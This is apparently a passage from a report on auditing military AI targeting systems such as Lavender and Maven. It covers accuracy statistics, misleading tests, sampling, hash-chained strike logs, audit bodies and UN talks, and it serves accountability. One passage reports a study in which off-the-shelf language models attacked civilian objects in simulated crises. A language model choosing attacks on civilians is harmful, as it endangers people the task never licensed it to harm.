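The best-known accuracy figure for an AI targeting system comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), a +972 Magazine and Local Call investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, using features it had learned from known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

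The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff judged about 90 percent of the selections correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

The 90 percent is a precision figure, the right kind to ask for, because the staff sampled people whom the system had flagged. If it held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 were flagged by mistake. That would be about one in 600 non-fighters in a population of 2.3 million, compared with one in 50 in the invented example. The number of flags in that example is similar only by coincidence, and it is not evidence that half of the people Lavender marked were civilians.

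It is less clear what the staff counted as a correct identification. +972 Magazine describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. These groups differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, more than 10 percent of the people marked were civilians.

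The army also changed its targeting criteria after the test. An officer identified as B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army also used a broader definition of an operative that included police and civil defence staff. The 90 percent accuracy rate can't be assumed to apply in those periods.

Errors also occurred after Lavender had picked a name. The army had to link each person to a phone and a house, and B. said most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking whether the named person belonged to Hamas would not catch these mistakes. If the name, the phone and the location were each right 90 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

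The remaining human check could not have caught many of these mistakes. The sources said officers checked only that a supposed junior militant was a man, often by listening to his voice. Any man Lavender had marked by mistake would therefore pass.

Precision also leaves out everyone else in the building. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the person targeted and ten bystanders. Civilians make up 92 percent of the dead if precision is 90 percent, and 91 percent if the target list is perfect. If precision stays at 90 percent but each strike kills only one bystander, the civilian share falls to 55 percent. The number of bystanders the army was willing to kill, which two sources put at up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant, could matter far more than the accuracy of the list.

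Israel rejects much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. It also said analysts must independently verify every target.

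The claim that Israel has no predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of a data science and AI centre in Israeli military intelligence. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The claim about verification is harder to judge, because written rules may well have required a full check that officers skipped under pressure.

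No one has published a document supporting the 90 percent figure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to Israel's systems. The army could answer the reports by releasing the sample size, the definition of a correct result and the share of names that analysts rejected.

### Maven's test results

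The usual comparison between Maven and human analysts dates from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, gives Maven's success rate at identifying objects as about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The system has changed since then, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the software used in Iran.

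The accuracy figures were incomplete even in 2024, because the summary gives no rate of false alarms. Software that labelled every large object a tank would find all the tanks, but it would also mislabel every other large object. A fair comparison would also require testing people and software on the same images and reporting how long each took.

Early on, Maven's developers had trouble making any such comparison. The journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China that they had no baseline for human performance. They also argued that the software was meant to search more territory than people could and then let people check what it found.

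The argument is reasonable if the checking is thorough. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but that during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A tool with poor precision can still help a careful analyst, but it is dangerous if the analyst accepts every detection.

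Newer official statements are much vaguer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, says in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it can pick out objects with "high accuracy." The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* reports the program's progress as an 80 percent improvement in latency, which is the delay before the software produces a result and does not measure whether the result is right.

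The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has begun to accredit models against formal criteria. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had approved two models, one of them in Maven, and had created a standard model card, a short document that normally describes a model's purpose and test results. Outsiders would learn more from a published card, even a redacted one, than from the news that a model had passed.

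Manson's assessment in 2026 was mixed. Since 2023 the military has collected images of Chinese ships to train its software, which became good enough to demonstrate to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But she told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

An Air Force experiment produced a more favourable result for AI, but it did not test Maven. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several tools produced plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. This is good evidence that AI can beat people at a planning exercise, although choosing the best of several tools after the test tends to overstate that tool's performance. The experiment doesn't show how well software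 can distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

Maven may not have a single accuracy rate. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes uses ranging from intelligence analysis to supply chains and budgets. A useful figure would have to be for a specific model, version and task. Outsiders also can't easily request one because, as Kraus notes, Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years.

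### Tests that flatter the system

A reference label is the answer that testers treat as correct when they mark a system's output. If it comes from the same intelligence that trained the system, the test can't reveal errors in that intelligence. Suppose Lavender's reviewers looked up 300 flagged people in the army's files and found 270 listed as Hamas. They would report 90 percent accuracy. But if 60 of those 270 were police or civil defence workers, only 210 of the 300, or 70 percent, were fighters.

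Broad labels also make a test easier. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson described an early case in which Microsoft used just two classes, people and vehicles, because it found types of object too hard to separate in drone video, where some were only three pixels across. With only those classes, a model could be right every time it labelled something a person and still not help anyone tell a fighter from a child. Manson stressed that the software later improved.

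An officer's approval is even weaker evidence that a target was correct. If an army counts every approved target as correct, its accuracy rate measures only how often officers approve targets, and it will rise as they check less. If officers spent 20 seconds on each suggestion and rejected 1 percent, the system would appear 99 percent accurate.

Militaries can also get a low error rate by reviewing only the strikes that draw complaints. Suppose outsiders complain about 50 of 1,000 strikes, and reviewers find that 10 of those hit the wrong target. Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives an error rate of 1 percent, but that assumes the other 950 strikes were all correct. If a tenth of them were wrong, the true rate is 10.5 percent. The 20 percent error rate among the 50 reviewed strikes doesn't apply to all 1,000 either, because people complain more often when something has gone wrong. Admiral Cooper's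 figure of one active investigation from 13,629 munitions has the same weakness if anyone reads it as an error rate.

Maven's history shows that accuracy can fall when conditions in war differ from those in testing. Its early algorithms were trained mainly on footage of Middle Eastern deserts. In the green landscape of the Philippines, according to Manson, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine the software couldn't recognise objects in snow, or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, then recovered after the military collected new images and the suppliers retrained their models.

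The problem can be partly fixed, but fixing it takes time, and a fast campaign may do much of its damage in the first days. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A checker therefore needs to know whether anyone tested the deployed version on recent images from the place where the military is using it.

An average accuracy rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions. In a document carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon's test office made this point about weapons in general and told testers to report how performance changes with conditions. The accuracy rates reported for tanks in 2024 were about 60 percent in good weather and 30 percent in snow. If nine-tenths of the test images showed good weather and the rest showed snow, the average would be about 57 percent, but a unit fighting in snow would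 still get about 30 percent.

### How much a sample can show

Random selection solves the problem with complaints because every strike has the same chance of being reviewed, but a random sample can still miss errors by chance. Suppose investigators pick 60 strikes at random and find that all of them hit the right target. If the true error rate were 5 percent, the probability of finding no errors would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6 percent. The sample therefore rules out only error rates well above 5 percent. After a sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately three divided by the sample size.

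| Strikes sampled | Errors found | Error rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 to about 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0 to about 1% |
| 300 | 30 | About 7 to 14% |
| 3,000 | 300 | About 9 to 11% |

The ranges use 95 percent confidence, with a one-sided limit where the sample contains no errors. They depend mainly on the number of strikes sampled, not on the number in the campaign. But the same error rate means more lives lost in a larger campaign. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, about the size of the American one in Iran, a sample of 60 with no errors would still allow for up to about 650 mistakes.

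If the Lavender check covered 300 people, its 10 percent error rate would have a range of about 7 to 14 percent, or 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000 people marked. That range accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for mistakes in judging whether each person was correctly marked. A larger sample checked against the same faulty files would narrow the range without correcting those mistakes.

Reviewers also need a rule for cases they can't settle. If 30 of 300 strikes were errors and the evidence on another 45 is too weak to judge, the error rate in the sample is between 10 and 25 percent. Leaving out the 45 would hide that uncertainty, as leaving out unsettled cases does in counts of civilian deaths.

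Mistakes can also come in groups. One outdated database may cause errors in several targets on the same night, so 300 strikes from three nights are weaker evidence of the accuracy rate than 300 spread over a year.

Recall is much harder to measure by sampling, because reviewers have to look for fighters among the people the system did not flag. In the worked example, only one unflagged person in 481 is a fighter, so a random sample of 300 would more likely than not contain no fighters. Testers therefore tend to use lists of known fighters. Those fighters may be the easiest to find, which would make recall look better than it is.

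### Whether AI reduces civilian harm

TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has made civilian protection part of its sales case. According to Kraus, one of Maven's developers went further and argued that the ten people killed in the 2021 Kabul drone strike, in which Maven played no part, would have lived if the military had used AI to analyze its drone video sooner. Another developer told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human".

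The argument for AI is plausible, because software doesn't get tired and may notice a child at the edge of the picture. The claim about Kabul is partly testable. Investigators could run the software of the time on the saved video to see whether it would have raised a warning. They would also have to run it on strikes where the crew was right, since a program that warns about every strike would have warned about Kabul too.

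Testing whether AI reduces harm in general requires comparing strikes made with AI to similar strikes made without it. Before-and-after figures, such as those Shabibi examined for Somalia, rarely allow this comparison, because other things may change when a military starts using the software. In Gaza, the army used AI to generate targets while also accepting more civilian deaths per target, so the death toll can't show how much each change contributed.

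An accuracy rate that combines easy and hard targets can mislead just as badly. The table gives the number of strikes that harmed civilians in an invented case.

| Target | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated depots | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Homes in a city | 30 of 100 (30%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| All strikes | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) | 226 of 1,000 (22.6%) |

At depots, the risk was the same with and without AI, and at homes it was higher with AI. The overall risk was more than four-fifths lower with AI only because commanders used it mostly for depots.

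A military could avoid this without changing any attacks. It could give the same proposed targets to two teams, one with the software and one without, and later compare their decisions with what it learned about each site. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used a similar idea to compare language models. The study ran 90 simulated crises with three off-the-shelf models and counted how often each attacked civilian objects. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Google's Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90.

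Those models are now old, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how military versions would behave. The study also had no human planners, so it can't show whether AI is better or worse than people. But it specifies its measures exactly and counts attacks on civilian objects separately from the number of civilian deaths a model would tolerate.

Total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm per strike, and software that makes each strike safer may also lead to more strikes. GZERO Media reports Manson's figures that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure capacity, not the number of attacks. If attacks did rise from 1,000 to 5,000 while the average number of civilians killed in each fell from 0.2 to 0.1, total civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 500. With five times as many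 strikes, harm per strike has to fall by more than 80 percent for total harm to fall.

Supporters of faster targeting reply that strikes can also save lives. The retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strict rules in Afghanistan once stopped the United States from attacking the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. The question is fair, but nobody can count those deaths, and his argument would justify extra strikes only if they shortened the war. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran had not proved them right.

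### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

President Obama made the same kind of claim about drones in a May 2013 speech, quoted in Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*. He said that conventional air power was "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who later co-wrote the RAND report on civilian casualties, had access to data that could test this. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) reports that Lewis's study for the Joint Coalition and Operational Analysis, a US military research group, covered mid-2010 to mid-2011.

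Lewis found the opposite of what Obama claimed. Drone strikes were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft, according to a statement from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, whose director wrote an article on the findings with Lewis. The statement appears in Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*.

A comparison of accuracy rates depends on the choice of denominator. *Playing a blinder*, from Geographical Imaginations, quotes a finding that drones caused about as many civilian casualties per incident as crewed aircraft, but were ten times more likely to cause them per engagement. An incident is presumably an event in which civilians were hurt, and an engagement is any attack. The table uses invented numbers that fit both comparisons.

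| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 2,000 | 200 |
| Incidents with civilian casualties | 4 | 4 |
| Civilian casualties | 12 | 12 |
| Casualties per incident | 3 | 3 |
| Incidents per 100 engagements | 0.2 | 2 |

An official could say that drones were no worse than other aircraft in casualties per incident, while a critic could say that they were ten times worse per engagement. Both types of aircraft caused the same total harm in this example, so Truthdig overstates the difference when it reports, without the words "per engagement", that drone strikes cause ten times as many casualties.

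The study is strong evidence against the idea that drones were automatically safer, partly because the data came from the military itself. It is weaker evidence that the drones were the cause, because crews may have used them against different targets, or with different training and rules. In a later report quoted by Just Security, Lewis similarly warns against looking at the aircraft's characteristics alone.

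Differences in detection could also have affected the ratio. A drone that stays overhead after an attack may record casualties that a fast jet would miss, which would make drones look worse. But crewed aircraft often support ground troops, who can inspect the site and find more of the dead, which would have the opposite effect.

Outsiders can't tell how much any of this mattered because, according to Just Security, only the executive summary of the original study is available. A single table of engagements, incidents and casualties, broken down by aircraft and mission type, would have let them test both Obama's claim and Lewis's finding without naming a target or an informant.

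## Designing an audit when the records stay secret

Outsiders cannot see the data behind Larry Lewis's Afghan study, so they must either trust his figures or ignore them. A well-designed audit would keep a military's files secret but give outsiders better grounds for trust. People with security clearances would examine the records and publish the results. Everyone else could check that nobody had altered the records before the audit and that officials had not picked the cases.

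The military would log every target nomination and publish a short code each day, computed from the log, so that later changes to the log could be detected. Independent auditors would then draw a random sample of strikes, compare it with outside casualty lists, and publish error rates with uncertainty ranges.

### What the log has to contain

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) suggests a design standard requiring AI systems to record all their inputs and outputs, like an aircraft's black box or the US Navy's Aegis combat system. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people, Aegis recordings showed that the plane had been climbing, not descending towards the ship as crew members had reported.

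A targeting log needs an entry for every nomination, including those that reviewers rejected, because nobody can calculate precision without them.

| Log field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time of the nomination, and whether software or a person made it | Shows which proposed the target first |
| Software version and settings | Lets auditors rerun the same system |
| Dates of the data used | Exposes old records like the one at Minab |
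| Human changes, dismissed alerts and rejections | Shows whether review changed anything |
| Approval, with the time spent on it | Shows how quickly people accepted nominations |
| Weapon, time and aim point | Links the entry to a strike and to outside reports |

All units should use the same report format. Kwik describes hypothetical drones that mistake civilians for targets when they see a local clothing pattern from a certain angle. Each platoon commander might see one error and treat it as an accident, but someone reading all the platoons' reports could see that the system kept making the same mistake.

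### A fingerprint for each day's log

Each night the military would publish a hash of the day's log. A hash is the kind of code investigators use to show that nobody has altered a video file.

In a toy example, a log contains only the numbers 914, 3 and 20, which record that version 3 of the software made a nomination at 9:14 and an officer reviewed it for 20 seconds. The calculation starts with 1. For each number in turn, it multiplies the running result by 31, adds the number and keeps the last four digits.

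| Log entry | Original log | After a later edit |
|---|---|---|
| Time, 9:14 | 1 × 31 + 914 = 945 | 945 |
| Software version 3 | 945 × 31 + 3 = 29,298, so 9298 | 9298 |
| Seconds of review | 9298 × 31 + 20 = 288,258, so **8258** | 9298 × 31 + 90 = 288,328, so **8328** |

The military publishes 8258 that night. If someone later changes 20 seconds to 90 to make the review look more careful, the log will produce 8328, and the mismatch will reveal the edit.

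A forger could beat such a simple rule, because version 2 and 51 seconds also give 8258. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, produces a 64-character code, and cryptographers design these functions to make finding a second file with the same code practically impossible. Publishing codes from two unrelated functions would give some protection if somebody found a flaw in one.

The military should add a long, secret random number to each log before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short log, hash each guess and see which one matched the published code. Each new log should also include the previous day's code, so that altering an old log would change every later code. Newspapers and casualty recorders could keep copies of the published codes, which would stop anyone from quietly replacing them. Web browsers already rely on public logs built from hashes to catch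 fraudulent website certificates.

A matching code proves that the auditors are reading the same log the military had when it published the code. Publishing the code on the night of a strike is valuable because officers rarely know by then whether the strike will cause a scandal. If they later destroyed the log, the published code would remain with no file to match it. A code for the Dutch video of Hawija could have confirmed that the copy found years later was unedited, though it could not have located the missing recording.

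A matching hash does not prove that the log was complete or true. An officer could leave out a strike before the first hash went out, or enter a school as a barracks, and the hash would still match. Auditors can look for missing strikes by comparing the log with flight records and the number of bombs that left each depot.

A second recorder would also help. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, describes a design for countries that distrust each other. Each side supplies one of two processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Similarly, a military and its auditors could each run a recorder and investigate any nomination that appeared in only one. But both recorders would store the same false label if a person typed it in, so auditors need evidence from outside the military to test whether entries are true.

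### Drawing the sample and publishing the result

The auditors should be outside the chain of command and should draw their sample only after the military has published the codes. Otherwise officials could alter the chosen entries before publishing the codes. The auditors could use numbers from a public lottery held after publication to select the sample, so that neither they nor the military could influence the selection.

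Random checks also deter falsification. If auditors check a fraction *p* of all entries, and *n* of the entries are false, then:

chance of checking at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Aarne and Petrie's example, testing a random one in 1,000 chips gives a 63 percent chance of including at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. By the same calculation, if officers had falsified 20 log entries, a random sample of 5 percent of the log would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 percent sample would have an 88 percent chance. The auditors would still have to recognise the entry as false.

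The auditors would then search hospital records, local posts and databases such as Airwars' for deaths from the sampled strikes, and search the log for strikes described in those outside reports. The second search can reveal missing log entries, but its results don't belong in the error rate, because people mostly report strikes that went wrong. For strikes on occupied buildings, the auditors should also pay for local interviews, since RAND found that the military's video often misses deaths indoors.

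Auditors should question the people who reviewed the targets, not just read their notes. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that a written assurance is easy to fabricate, but false testimony is hard to keep consistent over several rounds of questions. This is plausible, although they know of no direct test of it in oversight conducted in secret.

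The public would see only a short table. This one uses invented results from a random sample of 400 strikes.

| | Software nominated the target | A person nominated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes sampled | 300 | 100 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 24 (8%) | 9 (9%) |
| 95 percent range | 5–12% | 5–16% |
| Evidence too weak to judge | 18 | 7 |

These results would not support a claim that AI made strikes safer, because the ranges overlap almost completely. If all 18 unsettled cases in the first column had harmed civilians, its rate would be 14 percent instead of 8. The auditors should also report how many outside allegations they received and how many they could not find in the log.

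### Who could run the audit

| Body | Access to files | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Strong | Weak, since the Defense Secretary can stop some audits and the president can dismiss the inspector | Good, apart from secret material |
| Legislature's auditor | Broad, but weaker for intelligence | Strong | Good, apart from secret material |
| Standing commission | Depends on the law that creates it | Good if members serve fixed terms | Good if the law guarantees it |
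| Allied panel | Needs each country's consent | Mixed, since members may have joined the same strikes | Poor if any member can object |
| International body | Usually none | Strong | Strong |

In the United States, the best auditor is probably the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. It has already examined the Pentagon's target database. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be removed by the president alone. The Pentagon inspector general's staff know the department's systems better and could help the auditors find records, but they should not choose the sample.

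A standing commission would suit countries whose legislatures have no such auditor. It could be in place before the first strike, whereas the Dutch commission on Hawija started work more than five years after the bombing. It would need the power to question people under oath, which the Dutch commission lacked.

An allied panel could help audit coalition strikes, where one country supplies the intelligence and another drops the bomb. But its members would have reasons to spare each other embarrassment.

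International bodies could gain access by giving up some independence. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a voluntary consortium of states that would set testing standards and could coordinate audits. Governments would do the testing with their own staff, without disclosing sensitive details. That makes the plan easier for a military to accept, but outsiders would still rely on each government's word about its own system.

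Parliamentary committees that oversee secret agencies may be unable to receive a full audit report. Malik and colleagues compared six of them and found that the laws giving them access to secrets often bar them from examining particular operations. They asked which committees could lawfully receive a notice within 72 hours of a commander authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. At most, the US intelligence committees, treated as a single body, could receive one, and only for covert action.

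An audit conducted after an operation ends would avoid some of these barriers. Britain's committee can consider a particular operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australia's committee cannot review particular operations even after they end. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.

Canada has a better model. Its committee may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons for blocking a review, and the committee may go ahead once the activity has ended.

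This comparison is Malik and colleagues' own reading of the statutes. They checked it with three runs of a language model, which matched their ratings exactly in only 53 percent of cases. But all three runs rated just one of the six bodies as clearly able to receive such a notice. The ratings for the power to compel evidence were the least consistent.

### Where current proposals stand

In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet conditions such as meaningful human control and traceability. It also called for immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force, and for common good practice for audits and post-attack reviews. The transparency proposal is more realistic than the moratorium because a single government could adopt it without waiting for others. The briefing doesn't specify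 how an audit would work.

Human Rights Watch wrote it for the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general. The General Assembly called for the meeting in resolution 80/58, which it adopted on 1 December 2025, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The United Nations reported a vote of 167 to 5. The United States and Russia had both opposed the text in committee, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

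The talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 were open to states, companies, academics and campaigners. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the United States stayed away and Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. Participants discussed options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but largely agreed only that more talks would be useful. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, sees a chance of a permanent forum but expects the great powers' reluctance to make it difficult (*AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

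On 30 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a follow-up resolution with the support of 171 states (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even near-unanimous support would not oblige any military to keep a log.

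Kwik proposes that militaries themselves assess AI systems repeatedly. Many countries review the legality of a weapon before they adopt it, and some review it again after a modification. Kwik points out that a dangerous flaw may appear in use even if the AI system hasn't changed. He wants reviewers to treat their approval as provisional, collect data on civilian harm during deployment, and restrict or withdraw the system when a pattern of errors appears. He presents this as best practice, not existing law. He also assumes that the military is acting in good faith, an assumption that would matter less with an outside audit.

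Malik and colleagues propose that a legislative committee receive a 72-hour notice of a system's likely targets and foreseeable side effects, and publish a redacted summary. Like Kwik's scheme, this is a non-binding academic proposal.

American law already sets a shorter deadline for some strikes. The Defense Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain operations to kill or capture specific people. Congress could amend the existing rules for these notices, and for the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties, so that both must include whether software nominated the target.

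### Would an audit help the enemy?

The daily code gives an adversary nothing useful. It has the same length whether the log holds ten nominations or 10,000. The log itself is a bigger risk, because a spy who obtained it would have a complete record of targets and sources. Auditors should therefore read it on military premises and take away only results that security staff have checked.

Detailed error rates could also help an enemy. The auditors could publish the overall rate and put breakdowns by weather or terrain in a secret annex, but outsiders would then not know which conditions are most dangerous for civilians. A legislature's auditor should therefore at least see the annex.

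### The cost in time

Software can write most of the log automatically. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. If each entry, excluding video, took up one megabyte, a day's log would be 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Written reasons from reviewers take longer. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 nominations a day would need about 42 hours of staff time, or a little over five eight-hour shifts. An officer who now spends 20 seconds on each person would need more than twice as long per decision. Supporters of faster targeting would object, but systems that leave no time for a 30-second explanation are among those that most need checking. Troops under fire could reasonably be allowed to add their reasons within a day, and the log would show that the entry was late.

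Kwik concedes that continuous monitoring would burden states with few resources, and suggests that they require manufacturers to build it in. States should insist on this before they buy. *Executive Summary* (Arguello, 2026), a policy brief that grew out of the Geneva talks, includes auditability among the issues in buying military AI and lists five governance questions to ask before signing a contract.

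### Keeping the auditors honest

Auditors depend on the government for their security clearances, and some may hope to work for the military or its contractors later. They also spend their days with officers and hear little from bereaved families. Fixed terms and a ban on military or contractor jobs for several years after they leave would reduce the pressure to favor the military. So would requiring a second team to repeat part of the work without seeing the first team's findings.

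Outsiders can also test the auditors. Suppose casualty recorders submit 20 incidents for which they have names, death certificates and strong evidence of who attacked, without saying which cases they consider strongest. If the auditors accept only four and give no reasons for rejecting the rest, readers should distrust the error rate they report. The recorders might be wrong about some cases, so a few rejections would prove little.

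The auditors must also be free to announce that officials refused them a file. In Britain, the prime minister helps decide which operations the oversight committee may examine and reviews its reports before publication. An audit of strikes should not give the head of government both powers.

### Governments that refuse

States at war may decline to take part, and recent diplomacy supports that objection. At a 2026 conference in Spain on responsible military AI, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations (Ermert, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028. Those talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a deal, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

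A legislature can require an audit of its own armed forces without a treaty, and a country can make an audit a condition of joining a coalition. The Netherlands' plan to ask partners for letters on civilian casualty reporting is a possible starting point. These measures wouldn't reach a government that faces no pressure from a legislature or allies, so investigators of its strikes would still have to rely on evidence from the sites.

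Even a government bound by such a law could try to avoid it. Malik and colleagues recognise that if a duty begins only with a formal finding, officials can avoid it by never making one. The duty to log should therefore begin with the nomination or the release of a weapon, whether or not anyone has classified the software as AI. A missing daily code would also be visible the next morning, whereas an annual report can be months late before anyone can be sure the government is withholding it.

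### The least a military should publish

Four facts about each strike would survive these objections if the military published them after a fixed delay, such as one year.

| Fact | Why long-term secrecy is hard to justify | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | People at the site already know it | Match the strike to reported deaths |
| Place | Neighbours and satellites can see the damage | Find strikes that nobody reported |
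| Weapon type | Fragments and damage often reveal it | Settle disputes like the one over Lamerd |
| Whether software nominated the target | The answer alone says little about how the software works | Look for harm linked to AI nominations |

The last fact is the riskiest to publish, because an enemy with thousands of answers might work out which kinds of target the software tends to find. Delaying publication by a year would reduce the risk, since the software and the enemy's habits would probably have changed by then. If an entry still had to stay secret, the minister could postpone its publication by giving a reason and an end date, as in Canada. The military should publish the number of postponed entries so that outsiders know how many strikes are missing.

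The entry should state whether software proposed the target before any person did, only ranked or displayed a target that people had already chosen, or played no part. If Maven "supported" almost every strike in Iran, asking only whether AI was involved would produce thousands of identical answers. "Unknown" should be a permitted answer and counted separately. Even that answer would have been clearer to Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family than the two different replies CENTCOM gave.
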